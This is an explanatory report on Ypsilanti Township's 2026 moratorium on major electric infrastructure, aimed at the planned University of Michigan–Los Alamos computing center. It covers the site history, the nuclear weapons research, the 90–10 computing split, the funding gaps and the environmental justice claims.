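# Ypsilanti Township's moratorium on electrical infrastructure and the University of Michigan–Los Alamos computing center

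## The township, the computing center and the August 2026 vote

On 18 August 2026 the Board of Trustees of Ypsilanti Township, a community of about 55,000 people in southeastern Michigan, voted unanimously to halt new major electric utility infrastructure for 180 days. A week earlier the University of Michigan (U-M) had chosen a site in the township for a $1.25 billion computing center planned with Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The center would need its own electrical substation. Michigan's public universities do not have to follow local zoning, so the board could not refuse the building and instead paused the infrastructure that would supply its power.

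The electrical moratorium lasts 180 days from the vote, until mid-February 2027, although the word "ban" in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Michigan township combats nuclear weapons data center by passing ban* suggests something permanent. It applies to a class of infrastructure rather than to the project specifically. Based on the wording in 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*, that class includes equipment that serves data centers of several sizes, artificial intelligence facilities, high-performance computing centers, factories and other heavy users of electricity.

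Township officials gave a planning reason for the vote. Doug Winters, the township's attorney, told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that the board wanted to check its land-use rules against the amount of power the utility plans to deliver. Brenda Stumbo, the township supervisor, said in WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure* that the substation had to be in the right place and that the township needed ordinances requiring any electric company "to go through a process." Officials also openly opposed the center itself. In Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* (2026), published six days before the vote, Winters said the township did not want the center anywhere within its borders. The review may well be genuine, but a finding that the substation could go ahead with better screening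 and less noise would not satisfy the officials who ordered it.

U-M told WXYZ that it was evaluating the resolution, and the utility said much the same. U-M's governing board then approved construction spending in November 2026, and construction is due to begin in late 2027, according to WXYZ's *U-M regents approve supercomputing facility in Ypsilanti Township despite community opposition*. An August article in Tom's Hardware mistakenly referred to a groundbreaking.

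### The parties

Ypsilanti Township lies southeast of Ann Arbor, the home of U-M's main campus, and surrounds the city of Ypsilanti, which has its own government. A Michigan township is a local government below the county level. This one is a charter township, which gives it broader powers under state law and some protection against annexation by neighboring cities. Voters elect its seven-member board, made up of a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and four trustees. Stumbo, the supervisor, is the board's most prominent member. Winters holds no elected office but has made much of the township's case in public.

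Truthout's *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a “Trojan Horse” for Nuclear Research* reports that Black residents make up 30 percent of the township's population and Latino residents 7 percent. It puts income per person at $36,162 in the township and $52,339 in Ann Arbor. Winters and the local state representative, Jimmie Wilson, call the choice of site environmental racism. U-M responds that it looked first at its Ann Arbor campus but found no property there with the necessary infrastructure, in particular a connection to high-capacity power lines.

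U-M is a public university, and the state's voters elect its eight-member Board of Regents. U-M owns the land and leads the project, under the direction of Steven Ceccio, its special advisor for strategic initiatives. The law treats U-M differently from a private developer. In *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* (LeClaire, 2026), Stumbo said U-M can skip local planning review, fire safety checks and building permits. U-M also does not pay local property taxes.

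LANL developed the first atomic bombs and still works on the American nuclear arsenal, partly by simulating how weapons behave. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Some press reports place it in the wrong department. 404 Media, for instance, links it to the Department of Defense by describing its staff as the Pentagon's nuclear war scientists.

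The fourth party is DTE Energy (DTE), the utility that would build the substation at U-M's expense. It supplies electricity to 2.3 million customers in Southeast Michigan, according to CBS News' *DTE considering site between Milan, Dundee for gas-fired electric power plant*. DTE is an investor-owned company, although 404 Media calls it "Michigan's power authority," which could suggest a government body. A state agency, the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC), regulates its service and rates. DTE told WXYZ that it has an obligation to serve all residents and businesses in the township and would work with both the township and U-M.

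### Zoning, moratoriums and substations

American local governments usually control land use through zoning. A zoning ordinance divides the territory into districts and lists what owners may build in each, often with limits on height, noise or distance from the property line. The site U-M chose, 144 acres on Textile Road beside the Huron River, is in a light industrial district. U-M points out on its project page that the township had earlier approved a large Amazon distribution center there, and argues from this that the land suits development. U-M does not legally need this argument, because the township's zoning does not bind it.

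A local moratorium temporarily halts some kind of development while officials write rules for it. Several Michigan communities have adopted one for data centers. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) describes a pause in the state capital from 27 July 2026 to 25 January 2027. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu said that the city would use the time to draft regulations, including a definition of a data center, and could not promise to keep data centers out forever. Dexter Township's *Public Participation Encouraged at Upcoming Planning Commission Meetings* (2026) explains that the township, which is also in Washtenaw County, adopted a 180-day pause although no company had proposed a data center there. Ypsilanti Township's pause is of ordinary length, but it applies to electrical infrastructure, while Lansing and Dexter Township paused data centers themselves.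 Pausing data centers works against a developer who needs local approval but does little against a university that does not need it.

A substation is a fenced yard of transformers and switches. Power travels long distances at high voltage because this requires less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat. The substation's transformers lower the voltage to a level that buildings can use. A substation passes on power from plants elsewhere and generates none itself. Bridge Michigan, reporting on the eve of the vote, wrote that DTE's substation would generate enough power for 80,000 homes, and Winters spoke in the same article of its producing more energy than the rest of the township uses. Both were describing how much power the substation could deliver. A substation's neighbors live with transformer hum, lighting, high-voltage lines and the loss of open land, but not with a power plant's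 smokestacks.

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate at which a site draws power. U-M expects the center to draw about 50 MW when it opens and up to 100 MW some years later. WEMU reports the substation's capacity as 110 MW. Divided among the 80,000 homes Bridge Michigan cites, that is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per home, about what a hair dryer uses. The computing center could draw close to the full 110 MW around the clock.

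The computing center needs so much electricity because high-performance computing splits a large problem into pieces that thousands of processors work on at once, exchanging results as they go. To simulate weather, for example, a program can divide the atmosphere into small cells and calculate the conditions in each, step by step. Smaller cells give a more detailed simulation but require more processors. Ceccio says in The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility* that computers get ever larger as the questions get more complicated. Nearly all the electricity that goes into processors comes out as heat, so a building full of them also needs a large cooling system.

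### "Research computing center" or "data center"

U-M calls the project a research computing center and objects to the term "data center." At a chamber of commerce event in September 2025, Ceccio joked that his office has a jar where anyone who uses the wrong name must put a quarter. Ann Arbor Observer's *Don't Call It a Data Center* also describes the slide behind him, which defined computing facilities as places that run complex tasks and simulations for science, and data centers as places that store and distribute data for uses such as social media and online gaming.

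U-M bases its case on the center's purpose and scale. The center would have no cloud, streaming or e-commerce customers, and U-M says it would use less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centers.

Opponents consider the facility a data center because of its equipment. "Make no mistake, this is a data center," Winters said in CBS News' *University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing and data*, and the critics in Truthout's report argue that it will in effect operate like one. It would be a large building full of processors, with a dedicated substation, water for cooling and emergency generators. U-M partly agrees, saying that the facility resembles a commercial data center but serves a different purpose (Epperson, 2026, *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*). Epperson also noticed that U-M states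 the center's size in megawatts, as commercial developers do. National laboratories normally rate their supercomputers in FLOPS, a count of calculations per second. U-M has not given that figure because it will decide the computing power during design.

Both of U-M's arguments have weaknesses. The slide's definition of a data center is out of date, because commercial data centers now do a great deal of heavy computation, above all to train and run AI models, and U-M lists AI among the uses for its own center. The energy comparison holds only for the very largest commercial projects, because 100 MW is less than a tenth of a data center's power use only if that data center draws more than 1,000 MW. Many commercial data centers use less than the 50 MW with which U-M would start. The claim about purpose is stronger. Although neighbors would find it hard to tell the two buildings apart, a center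 that runs scientific simulations for a university and a national laboratory is a different enterprise from one that rents out computing to businesses.

Some news outlets describe the project in stronger terms than its opponents do. 404 Media and Tom's Hardware call it "hyperscale," a word for the largest class of data centers, which cloud and AI companies build for themselves or lease whole. The term has no fixed threshold, but it fits poorly here. FOX 2 Detroit's *UM approves $1.25B supercomputing center in Ypsilanti Township* uses it only for a different project, in nearby Saline. Bridge Michigan's term, "private data center," fits no better, because a public university would own the facility.

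The name could become legally important. Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson supports a one-year moratorium on new data centers in Michigan, according to Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). Winters expects it to cover the computing center, but whether it would depends partly on how legislators define a data center, and U-M has good reason to want a definition based on purpose. The name doesn't affect the township's electrical moratorium, because the resolution lists both high-performance computing centers and data centers as heavy users.

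### How large the building would be

U-M plans a 240,000-square-foot federal research facility, where LANL's work would include classified research, and an academic facility of about 50,000 square feet for unclassified research. The building, about 290,000 square feet in total, would stand on 124 acres of the site, and U-M says it would keep about 80 percent of that land as green space. The other 20 acres are for the substation. The academic facility would take up about a sixth of the floor area, but Michigan Public reports that U-M researchers would use only about 10 percent of the computing capacity and LANL the other 90 percent.

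404 Media and Tom's Hardware give a smaller figure for the whole project, 220,000 square feet. That figure probably comes from an earlier stage of planning, when U-M put the LANL part alone at 220,000 to 250,000 square feet, as the Ann Arbor Observer reported. Using 220,000 as the total leaves out the academic facility.

The other figure, 150,000 square feet, appeared with the regents' decision in November. FOX 2 Detroit gives it as the size of the building. WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (2026) gives it as an area of land, but it is less than three and a half acres, too small to be the site. WEMU lists the figure alongside a cost of $450 million for an initial phase, a little over a third of the $1.25 billion total. Most likely, 150,000 square feet is the size of that first phase and the 290,000 on U-M's project page is the size of the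 complete center.

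## What the computers would be used for and who would pay

LANL would use most of the computing center, and nuclear weapons research would be a large part of its work there. Officials at both institutions have confirmed this, although U-M's public descriptions usually mention medicine and energy first. Neither institution has said how much of the computing would go to weapons, and LANL has not committed any money to the building.

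### How simulation takes the place of nuclear tests

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992. Jay Coghlan, who directs the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, said in an interview for WEMU's *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear* that the country had carried out about 1,100 full-scale tests before then. The Stockpile Stewardship Program followed in 1993. Epperson describes it as a combination of physical experiments and computer simulations that the government uses to maintain about 3,700 weapons without detonating any.

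The main problem is that the weapons age. In a modern weapon, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, called a pit, until a nuclear chain reaction begins, and the energy from that explosion sets off a second, larger one. Over decades, the plutonium decays and damages its own structure, and the explosives and plastics change chemically. Scientists take sample weapons apart, measure the changes and run experiments on the materials without setting off a nuclear explosion. They enter the measurements into a program that divides the weapon into cells, as a weather simulation does with the atmosphere. The program calculates how material, heat and neutrons move through the weapon in time steps much shorter than a millionth of a second. Scientists test the program on designs that the United States exploded before 1992, comparing the results with the recorded data, before using it to estimate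 whether a weapon with aged or replaced parts would still work.

The simulations take so much computing because they are so detailed. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the computer does about sixteen times as much work. Scientists also repeat each simulation with slightly different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, the U-M historian Joy Rohde (2026) traces one of the standard techniques, the Monte Carlo method, to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The method follows many randomly chosen neutron paths and averages the results. Halving the random error requires four times as many paths.

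LANL also wants computers for artificial intelligence. Its director, Thom Mason, told Exchange Monitor (*Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*, 2026) that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are useful on classified material because the records of past nuclear tests are too extensive for one person to absorb.

### What officials have said about weapons work

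The partners did not mention nuclear weapons when they announced the project in December 2024. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *University of Michigan, Lab to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024) said that one of two computing centers would address "critical national security AI challenges" and the other would serve academic researchers. The University of Michigan's *Legislative support bolsters U-M, Los Alamos computing facility* (2024) listed national security, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and energy as subjects for the classified research. Residents had to infer that national security included nuclear weapons, though anyone familiar with the laboratory could have guessed it.

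LANL officials were more direct in early 2026. At an open house in the township on 29 January, the *Michigan Daily*, U-M's student newspaper, asked J. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of LANL, whether the laboratory would use its portion for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," he replied, as quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), an article hostile to the project. The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that also drew on the student newspaper, adds that Fitch expected weapons research, including research on plutonium pits, to be a big part of the center's mission. He described two computers that would together need 55 MW, one of them reserved for restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (Salem,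 2026) reports that a LANL spokesperson also confirmed the weapons and pit research by email.

Research on pits does not require any plutonium in Michigan, because scientists can simulate how a pit ages or performs. U-M's assurances are consistent with this. In July 2026 Domenico Grasso, then U-M's president, and Mason sent a letter answering questions from Debbie Dingell, who represents the township in Congress. Grasso (2026) and Mason said that nobody would produce or store nuclear weapons at the center, and that it would hold no nuclear materials and do no manufacturing. On its project page, the University of Michigan also rules out real-time support for military operations during a conflict or national emergency. But Grasso and Mason also wrote in the July letter that the research could serve LANL's "core mission of providing nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military."

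In answer to a question about security risks, U-M says on the project page that facilities handling "sensitive information" are at specialized federal sites, not in university research environments. That is difficult to reconcile with LANL's work at the center, which would include classified research. If Fitch's account is right, one of the computers would hold some of the most sensitive information the government has.

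### The 90–10 split

U-M held a town hall in the township on 9 September 2026. Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026) describes Ceccio, the project lead, trying to explain through constant interruptions that the research could bring dramatic improvements in clean energy and cancer treatment. Andy Melichar, a community advocate who had been obtaining documents through public records requests, said the operating agreement gives 90 percent of the center to LANL and 10 percent to U-M, and asked how the project served the university's educational mission. According to Truthout, the moderator seemed to reject the premise, but Ceccio confirmed that the 90 percent figure was "accurate." He added that U-M was working with LANL partly because the collaboration served U-M's own research and teaching.

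Ceccio's confirmation is important because U-M had disclosed so little about the agreement. Debbie Dingell asked for full public disclosure of the agreement in a press release summarized in her office's *Latest News*. Township officials also use the 90–10 split in their legal argument about whether this is really a university project.

The split would give LANL about 90 MW of the planned maximum of 100 MW, and U-M about 10 MW. In his interview with WEMU, Coghlan instead gave figures of 100 MW for LANL and another 10 MW for U-M, a total of 110 MW, which is more than U-M plans. He also said that LANL would have ten times as much working space as U-M, but under the plans it would have about five times as much.

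LANL would use some of its 90 percent for work other than weapons. LANL scientists have used high-performance computing to model wildfires, the spread of disease and Arctic sea ice, and they also study how to protect the power grid from cyberattack. Epperson asked how much of the center would go to national security and how much to basic science, but U-M and LANL referred most specific questions to each other. Coghlan, who estimates LANL's priorities from its budget, says about $6 billion of the $7 billion it receives each year, or 86 percent, pays for nuclear weapons research and production. If LANL divided its computing the same way, weapons would take about 77 percent of the whole center. This is only a rough guide, because the weapons budget also pays for making pits, which is expensive but needs comparatively little computing.

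Fitch's account of two computers does not establish how much of the work would involve weapons either. If both were LANL's, the second could do a good deal of other work, but if the second were U-M's, LANL's only computer would be the one for weapons data. The most useful evidence is from Ceccio, who had no reason to exaggerate. He told Epperson that the primary purpose would be to continue LANL's existing classified work, including research on nuclear weapons.

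U-M's own descriptions emphasize medicine and other non-weapons research. Grasso (2025) told Dingell in December that high-performance computing enables advances in "medicine, climate modeling, energy research, and national security." U-M's project page lists five examples of what more computing could do, none of which concerns weapons. One is an artificial intelligence tool that examines brain tumor tissue during surgery. U-M says the tool has reduced the rate of leftover cancer from one in four to one in 25. Another combines heart scans with a model of blood flow to estimate the stiffness of a patient's arteries within an hour. Melichar calls this emphasis "medical-washing."

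U-M's researchers have a case for more computing. Todd Hollon, a U-M neurosurgeon, told FOX 2 that his lab studies only brain tumors because it lacks the computing power to extend its methods to other cancers. In WEMU's *U-M president defends Los Alamos computing center* (2026), Grasso says the medical school wants to lead the country in using artificial intelligence and needs a powerful computer to do so. At the regents' meeting in November, he compared U-M's current capacity to a rotary-dial phone, according to Michigan Public.

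These arguments explain why U-M wants its 10 percent. U-M justifies the other 90 percent by the value of working alongside LANL. Their researchers have published nearly 2,000 papers together, and LANL manages $40 million in research contracts with U-M. Ceccio told Epperson that LANL's people are at the "bleeding edge" of computing and that U-M's researchers advance by working with them. That is a reasonable argument for collaboration, but the two institutions have collaborated for decades without sharing a building. Melichar goes too far in accusing U-M of hiding the weapons research, because U-M names nuclear stewardship on its project page. He is right that the examples U-M chooses don't represent what most of the computers would do.

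### Whether the center would help design new weapons

U-M describes LANL's weapons research as keeping the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Two physicists who spoke to Epperson think that description is out of date. Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the stewardship program is now putting a new warhead design into the arsenal for the first time. Stewart Prager, a professor at Princeton University, recalled that the program's early documents explicitly ruled out using it to develop new capabilities. He thinks simulation has since become good enough to do so. Scientists can use simulation code that they have checked against old tests to model a weapon nobody has built, but they have less reason to trust the results the more the design differs from those tested.

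The government has been modernizing its nuclear forces since the Obama administration. The work includes new warheads and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Epperson puts the cost at close to $2 trillion. Rohde's brief gives a minimum of $1.7 billion, presumably a misprint for $1.7 trillion.

Prager and Spaulding distinguish clearly between maintaining weapons and designing them. When Epperson asked Ceccio about the distinction, he didn't draw one, saying "It's all a continuum of activities" and that all of it was meant to strengthen national security. None of the exclusions on U-M's project page or in the July letter covers design, so LANL could design a new warhead on the Ypsilanti computers if someone else built it elsewhere.

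Coghlan told WEMU that the United States already has a reliable, well-tested stockpile, and that introducing weapons that have never been detonated would make it less dependable. Doubts about the new weapons could lead the government to resume testing, which President Trump has already called for. Defenders of stewardship could answer that good simulations are the best reason not to test, and that LANL would face more pressure to test if it had less computing. That answer works well for existing weapons but is weaker for new ones, because LANL could avoid doubts about an untested design by keeping the old one.

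Prager also suggests that the United States may be violating the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. This is the weakest part of the physicists' criticism. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not design work, and it has never come into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Prager argues more convincingly that better weapons encourage other countries to improve theirs, and he thinks Michigan residents should take this into account.

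Coghlan also worries about artificial intelligence in the command and control of nuclear weapons, the systems through which leaders would order their use. U-M's promise that the center will play no part in real-time operations addresses this concern, as long as LANL keeps to it. The promise does not cover artificial intelligence in weapons research, which Mason openly favors. The government promised "a more responsive nuclear weapons enterprise" in a 2025 document, quoted by Truthout, on the Genesis Mission, a White House program to speed up science with artificial intelligence.

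Keeping the center out of Michigan would not stop the design of new warheads, because LANL already does this work in New Mexico and is adding computers there. It might slow the work, but nobody can estimate by how much until U-M and LANL say how powerful the Michigan computers would be.

### A weapons laboratory as a university's partner

Mason presents the center mainly as an opportunity for science. In a September letter to the township community, quoted by Truthout, he called supercomputing "an essential tool" for LANL and said U-M students and researchers would be able to work closely with its scientists. LANL also has practical reasons to look outside New Mexico. Rohde writes that its site there is running out of the space and water that large computers need. In their July letter, Grasso and Mason said LANL was expanding its computing at Los Alamos for the next generation of machines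 and exploring options for later ones.

Rohde's policy brief, published in August 2026 by a program at U-M's public policy school, is the most detailed case against the partnership. She focuses more on the university than on the township. Her main evidence is the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified military research facility that U-M ran from 1946 at the airport near the rival site. The federal government sold U-M the property for one dollar on the understanding that the university would do defense research there. The staff worked on missiles and on radar and infrared surveillance. During the Vietnam War, some went to Vietnam and Thailand to assist the armed forces.

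In the 1950s, a committee of science and engineering faculty could not agree on a basic justification for U-M's role in the laboratories' weapons research, but it recommended keeping the laboratories because the contracts were so valuable. To connect them with the rest of the university, U-M set aside $250,000 from a combat surveillance contract for faculty grants. Psychologists and philosophers then described their existing interests in military terms to qualify, which defense officials called "painting projects blue." After years of protest, U-M adopted rules in 1968 against research whose specific purpose was to destroy human life, and the regents cut ties with the laboratories in 1972. Rohde finds no sign that the university's research suffered as a result.

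Rohde expects the computing center to repeat this pattern, with researchers who depend on LANL's computers or contracts drifting toward questions that interest LANL, even if no one tells them to. She quotes Fitch's hope for a "loop" in which weapons investment helps basic science and basic science helps weapons. To her, this means that a U-M scientist who improves a simulation method for cancer research may also be improving it for warheads. She also points out that a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts at Willow Run, while U-M's leaders now concede that they probably would not know what LANL was running in its part of the center.

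The brief's strongest point is the one about oversight, because it rests on what U-M officials have said about this project rather than on an analogy. The prediction about research is less certain. Rohde puts U-M's total research spending in 2025 at $2.16 billion, so LANL's $40 million in contracts equals less than 2 percent of one year's spending. That is too little to redirect a whole university, but it could considerably influence a small field such as computational physics.

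Military contracts at Willow Run brought U-M income from the start, and the university came to depend on it. For the computing center, however, U-M would spend or borrow most of the money first and then depend on LANL to move in and pay rent.

### The $1.25 billion and LANL's missing share

The State of Michigan (2024) announced that the project would receive $300 million from LANL, $850 million from U-M and $100 million from the state. According to U-M's project page, its share consists of $220 million in direct contributions and $630 million that U-M would "facilitate the financing of," which in practice means borrowing.

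| Source of money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LANL | $300 million | 24% |
| U-M, direct contribution | $220 million | 18% |
| Financing arranged by U-M | $630 million | 50% |
| State of Michigan grant | $100 million | 8% |
| Total | $1.25 billion | 100% |

Coghlan calls this "a real sweetheart deal" for LANL, which would contribute about a quarter of the money and receive nine-tenths of the computing. Rohde notes that U-M's $850 million is more than the $699 million of its own money it invested in research in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the burden, because it compares the cost of a building meant to last for decades with one year's spending, and LANL's rent may eventually cover much of the debt. Coghlan's charge also depends on the rent, because U-M would not be subsidizing LANL if the rent covered what U-M spent on the building.

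In return, the partners expect the project to create about 300 construction jobs and more than 200 permanent research positions. State officials said in 2024 that each research job would pay nearly $200,000 with benefits. The state's grant alone would amount to $500,000 per research job if the project created 200 of them.

LANL's $300 million contribution was in doubt by autumn 2026. "LANL has made no commitment of funds," Grasso wrote to Dingell on 8 October, in a letter quoted by Truthout. He said that LANL had contributed "indirect" funds toward the design but gave no amount. U-M's project page, updated some time after a 1 October town hall, says that LANL "will directly contribute $300 million" under an agreement with the university. Ceccio offered a possible explanation for the contradiction on 19 November, when he told reporters that LANL and other tenants would not invest capital at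 the start but "would help us defray the cost." The World Socialist Web Site, which quotes him, says that U-M would issue bonds backed by its general fund and that LANL's rent would help repay them.

LANL has not committed to paying rent either. Jennifer Talhelm, its chief communications officer, told Truthout that every activity would need a separate agreement on terms and funding, and that LANL and U-M had no further obligation to each other. She said the classified center "is not currently in the out years' NNSA budget profile." Out years are the later years of a federal budget plan, so NNSA, which oversees LANL, has not yet planned to pay for the center.

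This does not mean that LANL is about to withdraw, because NNSA plans only about five years ahead and most of the rent would fall due after the present plan ends. U-M expects the center to open in 2030, while WEMU reports fall 2031. The July letter had already described LANL's long-term computing plans as neither final nor budgeted. Still, U-M would have to begin construction in late 2027 and borrow for it years before LANL's first payment. Even a signed lease would probably depend on Congress funding it each year.

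If LANL never paid anything, U-M would be short $300 million and would also have to repay the $630 million without a tenant. That puts $930 million, or about three-quarters of the project, at risk. Assuming 5 percent interest over 30 years, repaying $630 million would cost about $41 million a year, and repaying $930 million would cost about $60 million. The $41 million would be less than 1 percent of LANL's annual budget, but about 6 percent of what U-M invested in research in 2025. Electricity and replacement computers would cost extra.

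U-M could limit the loss by building in stages. Its direct contribution and the state grant come to $320 million, so it would need only another $130 million for the $450 million first phase. The regents may have approved more than that phase, because *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project* (Allnutt, 2026) gives a much larger figure for what they approved. The two figures may cover different parts of the project.

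U-M could also look for another tenant or build only the academic facility. The second option would change the electrical plans, because U-M's share of the computing would need only about 10 MW, a small fraction of what the planned substation could deliver. LANL's funding could therefore affect the substation as much as anything the township does.

The state's $100 million grant has also been in dispute. In December 2025, Planet Detroit (2025) reported that Jimmie Wilson, the local state representative, had introduced a bill to cancel it, and that the township had passed a resolution with the same aim. According to Michigan News Source, Wilson accused U-M of a "bait and switch" because the site had grown and, he said, U-M had overstated the number of local jobs. The state had not yet released the money because it could not sign a grant agreement until U-M chose a final site. U-M's choice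 of Textile Road in August 2026 removed that obstacle. The grant is 8 percent of the project's budget, and U-M could replace it much more easily than LANL's rent.

### The "Tier 1 High Value Target" claim

Township officials also argue that the center would endanger residents. According to Epperson, the township claimed in a March 2026 memorandum that the center would make the area a target for foreign adversaries. In WEMU's *Fight over U-M/Los Alamos Center keeps rolling* (2026), Stumbo says that nuclear weapons research would make the area a prime target for terrorists.

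The claim gained an official-sounding name, "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk." Grasso and Mason traced the phrase to the township board's own Resolution 2026-05 and to letters from its attorney. They said that neither their institutions nor any state or federal agency had classified the center this way. Yet one of the questions they answered for Dingell was how they would protect residents given the project's "classification" as such a target, as if a security agency had made the judgment.

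A risk can exist without an official label, so showing where the phrase came from does not address the worry behind it. Grasso and Mason mainly answered that the center would be a scientific research building with no weapons or nuclear materials. Prager and Spaulding, who do not want to help the project, also told Epperson that the center was unlikely to become a target. The center would hold no nuclear materials, so an attack would not release radioactive material. It would also play no part in real-time operations, so an attack would not prevent the United States from using its weapons. Spies and hackers would have more interest in the center's classified data than an enemy would have in destroying the building. That is a serious security problem for LANL but poses little physical danger to the neighbors.

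The township has a better argument about emergency services. In the July letter, Grasso and Mason said that U-M's police would provide security with LANL, the county sheriff and the state police, and that the site would have controlled entry, cameras and guards. They also acknowledged that the local police agency normally remains the primary responder at a university building in its territory. U-M and the local police and fire departments still had to agree on who would respond to what and with which equipment. U-M pays no property tax, so the township would rely on a state grant to recover the cost of fire protection. A fire or medical emergency at the center is much more likely than an attack, and the township's firefighters could have to respond in a building where much of the work is secret.

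## The dispute over the site before the moratorium

From August 2025 to March 2026, the Ypsilanti Township board asked U-M to build the computing center at Willow Run, a former General Motors property elsewhere in the township. The board then opposed the project anywhere in the township. It focused on the center's power supply only after U-M had chosen the Textile Road site.

### How 20 acres became 144

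U-M bought the Textile Road site in two parts. On 17 October 2024 the regents approved the first purchase, 19.82 acres of vacant land for $1.5 million. Chatas (2024), U-M's chief financial officer, told them in *Vacant land located at 10221 Textile Road, Ypsilanti Township, Michigan* that U-M wanted the land for a computing center and that the land had no known historical significance.

U-M then planned to put the center on those 20 acres and the substation on six acres nearby, on Rawsonville Road. In early 2025 it found the six-acre parcel would not work. It turned to adjacent land owned by a railroad, and on 12 June 2025 the regents approved the purchase of about 124 acres. The center would now go on the railroad's land and the substation on the original 20 acres. Grasso (2026) and Mason gave this explanation in their July letter to Dingell and maintained that the project had not expanded.

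Losing a six-acre substation site explains why U-M needed more land, but not why it needed 124 acres. Grasso and Mason added that a larger property would let U-M keep the buildings away from parks and protect natural features. The price also suggests that U-M cannot build on much of the land. *10455 and 10635 Textile Road, Ypsilanti Township, Michigan* (Chatas, 2025) proposed paying $65,000 for each developable acre, or $8.1 million if every acre qualified. U-M paid $5.2 million, according to *Data Center Information*, Ypsilanti Township's web page on the dispute. At $65,000 an acre, that would cover 80 acres, a little under two-thirds of the parcel.

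The two sides disagree about how much the township knew. Winters says U-M misled local and state officials by describing a 20-acre site in its December 2024 application for the state grant. Chris Kolb, U-M's vice president for government relations, told Planet Detroit that U-M staff notified township leaders before the regents voted on the larger parcel. Grasso wrote in his December 2025 letter to Dingell that U-M had met with township officials many times since November 2024.

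Both accounts could be accurate. U-M may well have held the meetings, but by Grasso's own dates they began a month after the regents approved the first parcel, when the plan was still for 20 acres. Stumbo reacted to the larger purchase in an email to other officials on 26 June 2025, which Bridge Michigan obtained through a records request. She wrote that U-M's "money grabbing purchase of land should scare the hell out of" elected officials across the state. In late July, Winters learned that U-M had already spent about a year and a half negotiating over Willow Run, the township's alternative.

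### The request to move to Willow Run

On 19 August 2025 the board unanimously adopted Resolution 2025-23, which opposed the Textile Road site and asked U-M to build on the former General Motors land west of Willow Run Airport. According to Ypsilanti Township's *Information on Proposed Data Center* (2026), more than 300 acres were available there, including land leased by the American Center for Mobility, a testing ground for vehicle technology. Stumbo argued that the land was more suitable because heavy industry had already used it. Building there would also have spared more than 100 acres of undeveloped land along the Huron River.

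Government Technology's *University of Michigan Reconsidering Data Center Location* (2025) describes several other steps the board took that night. It hired Grant Trigger, an environmental attorney, at $300 an hour to prepare for a relocation or, if U-M stayed at Textile Road, to analyze its environmental review. Trigger had managed cleanup for the trust that took over General Motors' old properties after the company's bankruptcy. The board also asked its planning commission to consider allowing data centers in the industrial district around Willow Run and no longer allowing them in the district that includes Textile Road. The change could not bind U-M, but it would have removed a weakness in the township's position, because the township's ordinance allowed private data centers on the same land that the township said was unsuitable for U-M's.

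U-M agreed to look at Willow Run again but said it still preferred Textile Road. The township had no part in the talks, and Winters complained to Planet Detroit that there was "no transparency at all." On 29 January 2026, U-M showed plans for both sites at an open house (Kast, 2026, *Rep. Dingell, residents express concern after Ypsilanti data center open house*). Township leaders argued for Willow Run at a regents' meeting in February.

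This request may have delayed the center longer than the later moratorium can. In August 2025 U-M expected to start construction in 2026, and it now expects to start in late 2027. Grasso and Mason told Dingell that choosing a site was taking longer partly because Stumbo had urged a deeper study of Willow Run. U-M did not lose all of that time, because until April 2026 it continued design work that did not depend on the site. The township had no legal power over U-M and gained the delay by proposing a site that U-M was willing to study.

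### West Willow and the environmental justice argument

Environmental justice is the principle that poor and minority communities should not bear more than their share of pollution and unwanted development, and should have a real say in what others build near them. Winters argues that the center violates this principle because U-M and the federal government would benefit while the township would carry the burdens and collect no property tax.

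The income figures support him. Per capita income in the township is roughly 70 percent of Ann Arbor's and, according to figures in Bridge Michigan, about the same share of the county's. Ann Arbor's average includes many students with little income, so the gap between working residents is probably larger. The township says the substation would stand 500 feet from a low- to moderate-income housing community. Karen Lovejoy Roe, a township trustee, told the board that the township was still recovering from the fall in property tax revenue after the 2008 financial crisis and would lose more when U-M's land came off the tax roll.

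Black and Latino residents together make up about 37 percent of the township, a much larger share than in most of the surrounding area. Some supporters overstate this share. Wilson, the state representative, told Truthout that the residents are "mostly Black and Brown folks."

The Willow Run site, where the township was asking U-M to move the center, was harder to defend on these grounds because it is next to West Willow, one of the more heavily burdened neighborhoods in Michigan. Courtenay Hall, a resident of nearby Van Buren Township, described West Willow to the board in August 2025 as working class and predominantly Black. Expressways surround the neighborhood, and the airport adds to its pollution. Michigan's environmental justice screening tool, MiEJScreen, combines pollution with measures of how vulnerable residents are. It places West Willow in the 85th percentile, meaning its score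 is worse than those of about 85 percent of areas in the state, and places areas to the north in the 88th. Planet Detroit, which reported these scores, gave none for Textile Road, so they don't show which neighborhood is worse off.

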